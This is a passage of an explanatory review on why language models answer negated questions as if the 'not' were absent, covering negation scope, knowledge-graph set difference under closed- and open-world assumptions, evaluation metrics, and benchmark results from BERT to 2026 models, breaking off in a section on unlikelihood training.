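# Why question-answering models mishandle negated questions, and whether knowledge graphs help

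## What a negated question asks and what a knowledge graph holds

"What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" differ by one word, and no answer is right for both. A language model, a neural network trained to predict words in text, answers "Madrid" to the first question and often to the second as well, as if the "not" were absent.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) use this pair as their running example in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, and they found the mistake in all eight of the recent models they tested. This is odd, since the second question is in one way easier and has many correct answers, including Paris and Barcelona. Here, a *negated question* is a question whose correct answer depends on a negation such as "not", "no", "never" or "without". A *matched pair* is a question and its negated version, identical in everything else.

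One proposed fix is to connect the language model to a knowledge graph, which stores facts as named relations between entities such as Madrid and Spain. Whether this could work depends on what counts as an answer to a negated question and what information the graph contains about false statements.

### Three kinds of negated question

An *exclusion question* takes a set of candidates and removes some of them. The Spanish example is one, and so is "Who did not write Harry Potter?" In *Which bird does not have wings*, Shim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe the Harry Potter question as hardly worth asking because nearly everyone is a correct answer. Each question in their benchmark therefore combines a negative condition with at least one other condition. One asks for a rocket that Boeing did not produce and that weighs less than a given mass. The answer is Delta, which is listed in their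 graph as made by Lockheed Martin. They distinguish these from questions that only look similar, such as a request for a Boeing rocket whose mass is *not* a given figure, which can be answered by comparing two available numbers.

A *premise question* puts the negation into the situation it describes. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, asks what a round brush is an example of "if it is not used for hair". "Hair brush" is among the choices and so is "art supply". The question names a use to rule out, and the reader has to know what else people do with round brushes. (This item returns later as a test case for systems that use a graph.)

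A *passage question* may contain no negation, because the negation is in the text that comes with it. To build the dataset *CondaQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) paid workers to choose Wikipedia paragraphs containing a negated statement and write questions about what the statement implies. One paragraph explains that unprocessed palm oil is deep red because of its carotene. The question is whether a shopper who wants carotene should choose the oil by colour. The answer is yes, and it depends on the "un-" in "unprocessed". Negations of this sort are easy to overlook. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) includes prefixes and suffixes, words of exception such as "besides", and verbs with negative meanings, such as "refuse" and "lack". *CondaQA* contains more than 200 different negating expressions.

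A knowledge graph can clearly help with exclusion questions and might help with premise questions. It seems unlikely to help with passage questions, since the passage already contains the fact that decides the answer.

### Scope

To interpret a negated question, a system must find the "not" and identify its *scope*, the part of the sentence it applies to. Changing the scope changes the question. Barcelona is an answer to "Which city in Spain is not a capital?", and Lisbon is an answer to "Which capital is not a city in Spain?" Both questions use the same words, so a system that registered only the presence of a "not" could not tell them apart.

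Ravichander and colleagues measured how much the scope of a negation matters by having workers rewrite passages to change the scope while keeping the negating word. One passage about the 2020 coronavirus outbreak originally described a ban on both selling alcohol and carrying it outside the home. After the edit, only the sale was illegal, so the answer to whether someone could lawfully take a bottle to a friend's house changed from no to yes. Across the dataset, these scope edits changed the answers to 70.6% of the questions, close to the 77.7% changed by removing the negation altogether.

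Some test items, however, cannot detect a scope error. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) takes a question about what a reader may become on having to read a very dry book, with "interested" and "bored" as the choices, and puts "not" in two different places. The answer is "interested" whether the question asks what the reader may become if the book is not dry or what the reader may not become if it is dry. A system could attach the "not" to the wrong phrase and still get both right.

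Even building a matched pair raises problems of scope. Yoon and colleagues built theirs by rule, inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and then had another language model check that the negation covered the whole original statement and nothing else. About 17% of the 126,756 pairs failed. Of these, 84% used "never", which adds a claim about time that the original question lacks, as in "What is never the capital of India?" Human annotators also disagreed with one another about "never".

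### How a model arrives at an answer

Many of the systems in the literature on graphs rest on an *encoder*, a language model such as RoBERTa that reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers). On a five-way multiple-choice question the encoder runs five times. Each time the system joins the question to one of the choices, puts a special marker in front, and takes the vector that the encoder computes at the marker's position as a summary of everything after it. A small additional network converts this summary into a single number, the score *s* of that choice. The probability of choice *a* is then

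P(a) = exp(s_a) / Σ_b exp(s_b),

where the sum runs over all the choices *b*, and the system returns the most probable one. To make the scores useful, developers first *fine-tune* the model, which means that they train it further on a particular task, here on questions with known answers, so that correct choices come to score higher.

This procedure treats "not" like any other word in the input. The word changes the answer only if it shifts the summary vector far enough to reorder the scores. If "hair brush" starts well ahead of "art supply", a small shift in the right direction still leaves "hair brush" as the answer.

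A chat model, by contrast, has no list of choices unless the prompt supplies one. It writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At the last position of the prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a high-scoring one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, take all their measurements at that last position, since the next word depends on the scores there. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", the answer depends on whether "not" lowers the score of "Madrid", or raises that of another city, enough to put the other city on top. Current chat models can also write out some reasoning first, in which case they repeat this step many times before answering.

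### A small knowledge graph, and a subtraction

*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes a knowledge graph as a graph of data whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. Each edge and the two nodes it connects form a *triple* (entity, relation, entity), which records one fact. Here is a toy graph of eight triples.

| Entity | Relation | Entity |
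|---|---|---|
| Madrid | located in | Spain |
| Barcelona | located in | Spain |
| Seville | located in | Spain |
| Lisbon | located in | Portugal |
| Spain | capital | Madrid |
| Portugal | capital | Lisbon |
| Spain | borders | Portugal |
| Barcelona | hosted | Summer Olympics |

Real graphs are far larger. ConceptNet, the general-knowledge graph that Yasunaga and colleagues use for CommonsenseQA, has about 800,000 entities and 2.5 million triples, so a system retrieves a *subgraph*, the small part that seems relevant to one question. A crude method is to take every triple that contains an entity in the question, which for a question about Spain gives five of the eight rows above. Yasunaga and colleagues instead collect the entities on paths of up to two steps between entities mentioned in the question and the answer choice, and keep the 200 most relevant.

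Now take the question "Which cities in Spain are not its capital?" Collect everything with a "located in" edge to Spain, collect whatever stands at the end of Spain's "capital" edge, and subtract:

{Madrid, Barcelona, Seville} − {Madrid} = {Barcelona, Seville}.

This operation is a *set difference*, so it needs a set to start from. If we take "What is not the capital of Spain?" literally, the answer includes six of the toy graph's seven entities, among them Portugal and the Summer Olympics. People automatically assume the question is about cities. Shim and colleagues include this kind of restriction in their definition, in which a negative condition holds when a triple is missing from the graph and the entities at its two ends are of the types that the relation normally connects.

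Subtracting Madrid was safe because the graph contains a triple that makes Madrid the capital. Keeping Barcelona relied only on the absence of such a triple, since nothing in the graph rules Barcelona out as the capital. That step is valid under the *closed-world assumption*, the rule that a fact missing from the graph is false. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing fact is unknown. The triple (Spain, capital, Barcelona) might be true but absent from the data, and the same goes for Seville. The open-world answer, counting only what is certain, is therefore the empty set.

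In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) consider a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens. Under the closed-world assumption, the query returns many people. Under the open-world assumption, it returns nobody, because the graph could be missing any winner's US citizenship. They point out that a graph of positive facts can never give the answer "no" under the open-world assumption, while the closed-world assumption gives "no" even in cases the graph cannot settle.

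Spain has only one capital, but the eight triples don't include that fact. Intermediate rules are meant to capture this kind of knowledge by treating part of a graph as closed and the rest as open. The survey by Razniewski and colleagues describes one called the partial completeness assumption, which says that if the graph lists at least one object for an entity and a relation, it lists all of them. The graph lists a capital for Spain, so the rule treats that list as complete and returns Barcelona and Seville as answers. For the question "Which cities in Spain have not hosted the Summer Olympics?", the closed-world answer is Madrid and Seville, which happens to be true. The partial rule gives no answer, because neither city has any "hosted" edge.

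Whether a graph is read under the open-world or the closed-world assumption is partly a matter of convention. *Edge Labelled Graphs and Property Graphs; a comparison from the user perspective* (2022) notes that RDF, a web standard for storing triples, was designed with open-world reasoning in mind, whereas property graphs, another common format, were meant for closed-world querying. According to Razniewski and colleagues, most web-scale graphs operate under the open-world assumption. Real graphs lack many true facts, yet Shim and colleagues adopt the closed-world assumption, which they say is the convention in question-answering research on graphs.

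### Three ways to use the graph

A *fused model* combines a language model with a graph neural network, which gives each entity in the subgraph a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of the entity's neighbours. Developers train the two networks together, and both contribute to the score of each answer choice.

A system can also supply the graph as text, by retrieving a subgraph and writing its triples into the prompt. This is simple and suits chat models, but the language model still has to do the reasoning, and Shim and colleagues warn that it can invent answers.

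Alternatively, the system can query the graph directly. A language model translates the question into a *logical form*, a formal expression that a computer can run on the graph, roughly "located in Spain AND NOT capital of Spain". A database program then runs it, removing the capital from the list of places in Spain. The language model must put the NOT in the right place, but it does not have to work out which places the NOT excludes. In a fused model, or with the triples in the prompt, a neural network does both.

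### How to measure success

*Accuracy on negated questions* is the share of them that a system answers correctly, and how to interpret it depends on how the questions were made. For CommonsenseQA, Yasunaga and colleagues selected the test questions containing words such as "no", "not", "nothing" or "unlikely". Guessing among the five choices scores 20%, and filtering by words can let in questions whose answer does not depend on the negation. The dataset NeQA, from *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023), has 1,718 negated questions with two choices each. For part of it, the researchers negated ordinary questions, so that the original correct answer became the wrong choice and an original wrong answer became the correct one. A model that can answer the original questions but ignores the "not" gets all of these wrong. Such a model can score far below the 50% expected from guessing, and its score falls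 as its factual knowledge improves.

The *repeat rate* is the share of a model's correctly answered questions that get the same answer when negated. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) used an early, related measure. The researchers negated every question in five test sets ("Who didn't invent the telescope?"), scored models against the original answers, and treated a low score as good. Yoon and colleagues report the complement, the rate at which the answer changes. A language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing, and on a human-checked sample it agreed with the human majority 98% of the time.

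The repeat rate covers only questions that the model originally answered correctly. For the eight models in Yoon and colleagues' study, that was between 32% and 54% of the questions. The rate also doesn't measure whether a changed answer is correct. A model that called every question containing "n't" unanswerable would have a repeat rate near zero without understanding negation.

*Exact match* and *F1* apply when the answer is a phrase or a set. Exact match gives credit only if the system's answer is identical to the reference answer; for a set, that means every member and no extras. F1 gives partial credit. With precision P (the share of returned answers that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct answers that the system returned),

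F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a system ignores the "not" in "Which cities in Spain are not its capital?" and returns all three Spanish cities in the toy graph. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.8, which is fairly high even though the system misread the question. If the graph had 100 Spanish cities, the same error would give an F1 of 0.995. Exact match would be zero in both cases.

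## How often models answer as if the "not" were missing

Researchers have measured this failure since 2019, first on BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. Google trained BERT to predict words hidden in ordinary text. To test such a model, researchers leave a blank in a sentence and check which words the model rates most probable.

### Filling in blanks

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave BERT pairs such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" and compared the probabilities of two endings, here "bird" and "tree". BERT always gave the higher probability to the ending that was true of the plain sentence, so it was wrong on every negated one. A version with three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did no better. The set has only 18 subject nouns, but chance is unlikely to explain a score of zero for both versions.

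The sentences came from a 1983 experiment in which Fischler and colleagues recorded people's brain activity. About 400 milliseconds after a word, the brain shows an electrical response that depends on how well the word fits what came before. By this measure, "bird" fitted "A robin is not a" better than "tree" did. Ettinger chose the sentences partly because people also overlook the negation at first, though not in their considered answers.

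BERT did much better on a second set, which psychologists had written to sound natural. After "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", the true ending is "easy" and the false one "difficult". The smaller BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in 87.5% of these negated sentences and the larger one in 100%. On sentences written to sound less natural, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad", both versions scored 0% again. The percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so each seems to be based on about eight sentences. Ettinger doubts that naturalness made the difference and suspects that sentences like the one about smokers are more common in the training text.

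Kassner and Schütze (2019) ran a much larger test in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They took LAMA, a collection of facts rewritten as sentences with a blank, and inserted "not" by hand into each sentence or template, which gave 42,867 negated sentences. They counted how often a model's top guess stayed the same. On the largest group, about 20,000 facts, the top guess stayed the same 45.0% of the time for the larger BERT and 89.4% of the time for a version of ELMo, an older language model. BERT's top word after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" was "fly", which had a higher probability after "cannot".

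These figures include sentences where the original guess was wrong, so they are not quite repeat rates. A low figure also doesn't always mean that the model handled "not" correctly. For dates of birth, the larger BERT kept its guess only 0.3% of the time, but "not born in" followed by a year is rare in text, and Kassner and Schütze report that the guesses were often nonsense. BERT did get some items right, such as "Lexus is not owned by", where its first choice was Ferrari.

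To test whether BERT had just seen too few negated sentences, Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The corpus described 200 subjects using ten pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". The subjects fell into ten groups whose members shared the same properties. If a subject was good, "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true. The training text contained both kinds of sentence for 70% of the subjects and only one kind for the other 30%. The missing sentences were used as the test.

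The model completed sentences it had seen in training with 90% accuracy and those left out with 20%. It did equally badly on the positive and negative sentences that were left out. So this BERT could memorise a sentence with "not" in it, but it didn't connect "is good" with "is not bad" in either direction. When Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it labelled unseen sentences with 100% accuracy.

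### Negating ordinary test questions

*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) tested models on real questions about documents, which are closer to what a person might type than a sentence with a blank at the end. The paper fine-tuned a separate BERT model on each of five datasets. Each model had to pick out a stretch of the document as the answer or declare the question unanswerable. Sen and Saffari then negated the test questions and marked the responses against the original answers, so a high score means that the negation changed the model's answers little.

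| Dataset | F1 on original questions | F1 on negated questions, original answers | Second as a share of first | Training questions with "n't" that were unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 2.0 | 3% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 42.0 | 72% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 68.9 | 94% | 37% |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 16.1 | 48% | 17% |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 52.3 | 87% | 14% |

Sen and Saffari report that four of the five models returned the original answer to between 48% and 94% of the negated questions. Those percentages match the ratio of the two F1 scores, so they are an estimate from averages, not a count of individual questions. They also tested filler words, such as "really" or "actually", which don't change a question's meaning. On Natural Questions, the model's score fell by 4.6 points when questions were negated, slightly less than the 5.9 points it fell when filler words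 were added.

The model trained on SQuAD gave the original answer less than 3% of the time, but Sen and Saffari attribute this apparent success to a quirk of the training data. The people who wrote SQuAD's unanswerable questions often did so by adding a negation, so 85% of the training questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" had no answer in the text (last column of the table). A model could learn from this to call any question with "n't" unanswerable.

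### Reasoning about a passage

Ravichander and colleagues designed *CondaQA* partly to close off such shortcuts. Their workers edited each passage in three ways: paraphrasing the negated statement, changing the scope of the negation, and removing it. Each question therefore comes with four versions of its passage, and the answer sometimes differs between them. A model that learned to associate a certain cue with a certain answer would get some of the versions wrong. To check whether the edits left traces, the researchers trained a BERT model to identify the type of edit from the passage alone. It was right 34.4% of the time, a little better than chance. The passages in the test set also contain 75 negating expressions that never occur in the training set. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), which still used *CondaQA* as its main test three years later, notes that models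 can't solve it from the question, the type of edit or the negating word alone.

The best system in the original study, a UnifiedQA model fine-tuned on the dataset, answered 73.26% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.49% for people. Ravichander and colleagues give more weight to group consistency, a stricter measure that counts a question as correct only if it is answered correctly for every version of the passage. On this measure, the model scored 42% and people scored 81%.

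Part of that fall from 73% to 42% is expected because consistency requires correct answers on all four versions. If a model's errors fell at random across the versions, an accuracy of 73.26% would give a consistency of 0.7326⁴, or about 29%, and the human accuracy would give 70%. Both the model and the people scored higher than that. The low consistency score therefore mostly restates the gap in accuracy, and it doesn't show that the model answered as if the negation were absent. A wrong answer on *CondaQA* can also come from faulty inference about patents or palm oil, for example. The dataset shows that models in 2022 were well behind people at using negated statements, but it doesn't measure how often they ignored the negating word.

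### Whether larger models do better

Larger language models usually perform better than smaller ones. Negated questions became a well-known exception when an early version of NeQA, the set of two-choice negated questions, was among the winners of a 2022 competition for tasks on which larger models do worse. Jason Wei and colleagues then tested even larger models and found that scores on some of the winning tasks fell and then rose as model size increased, a pattern they called U-shaped.

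*Beyond Positive Scaling* tries to explain all of these curves at once. To answer a negated question correctly, a model needs to know the answer to the original question and also needs to register the negation. Suppose it answers a share *p* of the original questions correctly and registers the negation in a share *u* of cases, and suppose the two are independent. Where the right and wrong choices have swapped, a model that misses the negation is right only when it would have been wrong on the original. Its accuracy on the negated questions is then

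accuracy = u·p + (1 − u)(1 − p).

As long as *u* is below one half, more knowledge lowers the score. A small model with p = 0.6 and u = 0.1 gets 42%. A larger one with p = 0.8 and u = 0.2 gets 32%. If the next model has p = 0.95 and u = 0.9, it gets 86%, and the curve is a U. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models separately on answering the original questions and on telling a question from its negated version. Accuracy on the original questions rose steadily with model size. The ability to tell the two versions apart stayed low until a certain size, then climbed steeply. The climb came at a smaller size with better prompts, and also in a series of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further to follow human preferences.

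When asked the question directly, larger models scored lower in three of four model families. When the prompt included worked examples with written-out reasoning, scores rose with size in all four. Each score is based on 100 questions, so its standard error is up to five percentage points. To make the pattern easier to see, the researchers drew those questions from 944 whose original versions showed a clear gain with size. That is reasonable for studying how the two abilities combine, but it may make the falling scores look more typical than they are.

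Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found no such recovery in models trained only to predict text. One of their tests has 3,360 unfinished sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", each with a list of wrong endings ("painkiller", "drug", "medicine"). Their error score is the share of the probability on a model's top few words that belongs to words on the list. If the top three words have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is on the list, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, had the lowest error, and the error grew with size. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.083, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172.

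These error rates are far below the overlap that Kassner and Schütze found, but the measure is lenient because it accepts any word that isn't on the list, even an irrelevant one. The error rate also rose sharply when the prompt first stated the fact ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of").

*Instruction tuning* changed the picture, though not everywhere. This is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. On the unfinished sentences, InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3, with an error of 0.195. On most tasks that asked for a judgement it did much better:

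- Asked whether two words were synonyms or antonyms, GPT-3 was right 50.1% of the time, which is chance, and InstructGPT 68.7%.
- On one set of sentence pairs with added negations, where the model had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, accuracy went from 52.5% to 76.7%. Telling InstructGPT that the task involved negation raised it to 80.7%.
- On a set where negation reverses an inference, InstructGPT scored 47.0%, below GPT-3's 54.0%. A man who doesn't own a dog may still own some other mammal, and InstructGPT often missed this.

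Truong and colleagues point out that nobody outside OpenAI knew what InstructGPT's instruction data contained, so the model may have been trained on similar tasks. They add that ChatGPT, its successor, did well on hard examples in a small trial, and warn that their main findings might not hold for newer models.

On the evidence up to 2023, the two studies disagree less than they seem to. In both, larger models made the mistake more often when they had no further training. Further training and better prompts reduced the mistake, at least when the model had to choose or judge rather than continue a sentence.

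### Matched pairs in 2026

The most direct recent evidence is the benchmark of Yoon and colleagues, published in October 2026. It has 105,048 matched pairs from six existing test sets. PopQA and RippleEdits cover real facts, such as the capital of India or the occupation of the footballer Enrico Chiesa, though RippleEdits uses unfinished sentences instead of questions. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds cover facts about fictional people, such as who Vita Herrera's father-in-law is, and include documents that contain the answer. GQA and PTR contain questions about pictures ("What is the color of the clean shirt?"). The researchers made up to four negated versions of each question. From PhantomWiki they kept only questions with exactly one answer, because otherwise a model could switch to another correct answer and appear to have handled the negation.

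Yoon and colleagues asked each model the original question and the negated question separately. They checked whether the original answer was right, then whether the negated question got a different answer, and finally whether the new answer was of the right type, such as another city in place of a city. Models changed their answer in 28.9% to 62.6% of the cases they had originally got right. The repeat rate in the table is the percentage of those cases in which the answer stayed the same. Llama and OLMo cannot read images, so their averages leave out the two picture sets. The last column gives every model's repeat rate on the four text sets alone.

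| Model | Original questions correct | Answer changed | Repeat rate | Repeat rate, text sets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 37.4% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
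| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 39.7% | 45.2% |

Among the three Google Gemma models tested, the repeat rate falls as size increases. All three are instruction-tuned, so this fits the earlier finding that larger models improve once they have had such training. Across families, size and general ability predict the repeat rate much less well. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna answered far more of the original questions correctly than OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, but repeated its answers slightly more often on the text sets.

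The averages count each source equally, although the sources differ greatly in size. SynthWorlds supplies 840 of the 105,048 pairs but makes up a sixth of the score, or a quarter for the text-only models. Most of the models also did worst on it. Without it, the share of changed answers would rise from 60.3% to 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 48.0% to 51.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Format seems to matter as well. All eight models changed their answers less often on the unfinished sentences of RippleEdits than on the questions of PopQA, though both test real-world facts. Llama changed its answers 13.5% of the time on RippleEdits and 43.3% of the time on PopQA. InstructGPT had the same weakness with unfinished sentences in 2023.

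When a model did change its answer, the new one was of the right type in 87.2% to 97.8% of cases. This rules out the explanation for the SQuAD result, that models treat "n't" as a sign of an unanswerable question, because such a model would not name another city. The models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they had been more confident of it, so they make this mistake most often on the questions whose answers they know best. Yoon and colleagues also trace the mistake inside four of the open models and train one of them to make it less often.

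GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether two answers meant the same thing, so it graded its own answers. The researchers compared its grades with human ones only for Gemma 3 12B's answers. This probably matters little, because deciding whether "Madrid" and "the city of Madrid" are the same answer leaves little room for favouritism.

A bigger gap is that the paper doesn't state whether the models could write out their reasoning before answering, only that the open models always produced the most probable next token. Written reasoning could change the results a great deal for models built to reason at length. *Beyond Positive Scaling* found that worked examples with written-out reasoning turned falling scores into rising ones, on much weaker models. The two commercial models' repeat rates of 52.0% and 39.7% are therefore best read as applying only to the conditions of this test. The eight models tested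 also didn't include the strongest ones on sale when the paper appeared.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short premises, such as "Savir must be at the party", and asked yes-or-no questions about what follows from them. They turned written reasoning off wherever a model allowed it. Average accuracy across the models was 71.0% when the question began "Is it true that" and 58.4% when it began "Is it false that". It was 67.7% with "Does it follow that" but only 29.2% with "Does it not follow that", well below the 50% that guessing would give.

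### Whether the questions are too strange to count

One objection to these tests is that they measure how models respond to odd requests and provide little evidence about negation. Questions like "Who did not write Harry Potter?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" have too many correct answers to be worth asking. If a person did ask the second one, a helpful listener might assume a slip of the tongue and say "Madrid".

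Hasan and colleagues show that the wording of a negated question can distort the result. They asked the same questions with "Is it incorrect that" and with "Is it not correct that". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with "incorrect" and 17.5% with "not correct", and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% and 20.8%. We would expect scores that far below chance from a model that skipped the "not". But in English, "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" is usually a request for agreement, and a person who thinks he might be there would say yes, which the marking scheme counts as an error. Sonnet answered yes to 84.5% of the "not correct" questions and to 23.5% of the "incorrect" ones. Hasan and colleagues suggest this ambiguity as an explanation, which is plausible, but it can't explain the drop in scores from "Is it true that" to "Is it false that", because that wording has no such second reading.

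There is also evidence that context helps models handle negation. Truong and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Gubelmann and Handschuh, who used carefully controlled pairs of sentences and concluded that earlier tests had underestimated models' sensitivity to negation. Ettinger's sentences about smokers provide similar evidence.

In Yoon and colleagues' quality checks, the language model that checked the scope of each negation also checked for grammar and ambiguity. About 1% of the questions failed on grammar and about 5% on ambiguity. On a sample of 240, three human annotators all agreed about grammar and ambiguity in more than 98% of cases, and about scope in 77%. These checks make it unlikely that the questions are garbled or that the "not" applies to the wrong phrase. They do not answer the objection, though, because they did not test whether anyone would ask such questions. The model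 was instructed to "Judge grammaticality, not naturalness" and to accept questions with many right answers.

The pattern of the mistakes gives a better reply to the suggestion that models repeat the original answer as a charitable guess at what the user meant. Under negation, each model has a favourite answer for each type of question, such as a particular city whenever the question asks for a capital. If models repeated "Madrid" as a charitable guess, it shouldn't matter whether Madrid was the favourite. But Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when the original answer was not its favourite and in 34.2% when it was. The same difference appeared in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and source that the researchers could compare. A model that moves from "Madrid" to its favourite city, but is more likely to repeat the original answer when that answer is its favourite, is at least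 partly responding to the "not" and failing to act on it.

Even so, the objection limits what the repeat rates mean. Yoon and colleagues did not ask people to answer the negated questions, so there is no human rate to compare with the models' 37% to 71%. Other questions combine a negative condition with a positive one, like the request by Shim, Hwang and colleagues for a light rocket that Boeing did not make. These are closer to what a user might want to know, and a charitable listener has no reason to drop the "not" from them.

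## The view that training does not teach negation

One explanation for these mistakes is that a language model learns from text in which ignoring "not" costs it almost nothing. Developers train a model by hiding a word in a text, or cutting the text off just before it, and adjusting the parameters to make that word more probable. For a hidden word *w*, training reduces the *loss*

−log p(w | context),

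which is 0.11 if the model gave the word a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The loss depends only on what the writer wrote, and it makes no difference whether the sentence is true.

When a model is trained to predict words from their context, a context word is useful only as far as it helps the prediction. "Robin" is a strong clue to "bird", but "not" is a weak clue to any word, because sentences with and without it contain much the same words. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trace the problem to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a model can learn what a word means from the words around it. Their example is MPNet, an encoder meant to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. It gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 with "There is no doubt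 that global warming is real."

### An example with invented counts

Suppose that a training corpus contains 202 sentences of the following kinds. The counts are imaginary.

| Text before the hidden word | "bird" | "fish" | "tree" | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| A robin is not a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A (some other animal) is not a | 12 | 30 | 0 | 58 | 100 |

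A model can't learn much from two sentences, so to complete "A robin is not a" it has to generalise from similar ones. The crudest way is to pool all three rows. "Bird" then gets 92/202, or 46%, "fish" gets 15%, and "tree" gets 0%. Adding "not" lowers the probability of "bird" from 80%, but "bird" is still the most likely completion.

People mostly use negation to correct a mistake that someone might make. They write that a bat is not a bird, but nobody writes that a robin is not a tree, although that is also true. Ettinger points out that "A robin is not a" hardly constrains the next word. Thousands of endings are true, so each gets a tiny share of the probability, while the support for the false ending "bird" is concentrated on one word.

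The result would change if the corpus contained more negated sentences about robins. With 200 sentences in the second row instead of 2, in the same proportions, "fish" would have 130/400, or about 33%, and "bird" 23%.

A real network doesn't pool counts like this, but BERT's guesses follow a similar pattern. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) lists BERT's top words for several sentences. After "iOS is developed by", the top three were Apple, Google and Microsoft, and adding "not" left their probabilities unchanged. After "Charles Nodier died in", the top word was Paris, and it stayed first when the sentence was negated, though its probability fell from about 26% to 9%.

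### How often negation appears, and how often it matters

On this view, training data contain too few negations, and models can mostly ignore the ones that are there. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, tested this on eight datasets that researchers use to fine-tune and compare models. They trained a detector to find negating expressions and ran it on every sentence. Then they read the negated items in the validation sets and checked whether deleting the negation would change the correct answer. For example, the answer to "The teacher doesn't tolerate noise during a test in their what?" is "classroom" with or without the "n't". But the answer to "Where would a person live if they wanted no neighbors?" is "woods", which depends on the "no".

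| Dataset and task | Sentences with a negation | Negations that can be ignored | RoBERTa's score when the negation can be ignored | RoBERTa's score when it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 14.5% | 45.1% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| SST-2 (is a film review favourable?) | 16.0% | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| STS-B (how similar are two texts?) | 7.1% | 95.6% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 8.1% | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
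| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 8.7% | 97.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 8.2% | 100% | 0.64 | – |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 26.2% | 100% | 0.59 | – |

The scores are F1 scores, except for STS-B, where they are correlations with human ratings. The eighth dataset, COPA, has negations in only 0.8% of its sentences and none in its validation set. In general English text (reviews, conversations and books), 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences contain a negation.

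A model that skipped every "not" would therefore lose very little on most of these tests, and developers choosing between models by their scores would hardly notice. But some of the gaps in the last two columns rest on few items. Judging by the percentages, the negation matters in about 10 of the STS-B items checked, 20 of the QNLI items and 26 of the QQP items. The CommonsenseQA and SST-2 samples have about 100 items each.

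The view that training does not teach negation is weaker as an explanation of the cause. Negation is hardly rare if a quarter of English sentences contain one. It is less common in Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training text; *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites an estimate of about 9% of sentences. But even the BERT that Kassner and Schütze trained on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences failed to connect the two. Hossain and colleagues concede that the share of negations that can be ignored only weakly predicts how badly a model does. RoBERTa's score fell by 24% on CommonsenseQA and 21% on QQP when the negation mattered, although 45% of negations can be ignored in the first and 97% in the second. If models learned to skip "not" from fine-tuning data in which it didn't matter, the drop on QQP should be much larger.

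### Penalising the wrong word

If the training is at fault, different training should help. Ordinary training lowers the probability of a wrong word only by raising that of the right one, and a negated sentence has no single right word. Hosseini and colleagues therefore used *unlikelihood training*, which penalises a particular wrong word directly. If *x_u* is the word to avoid and *x_1 … x_T* is the whole input, the loss is

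L_UL = −log(1 − p(x_u | x_1 … x_T)).

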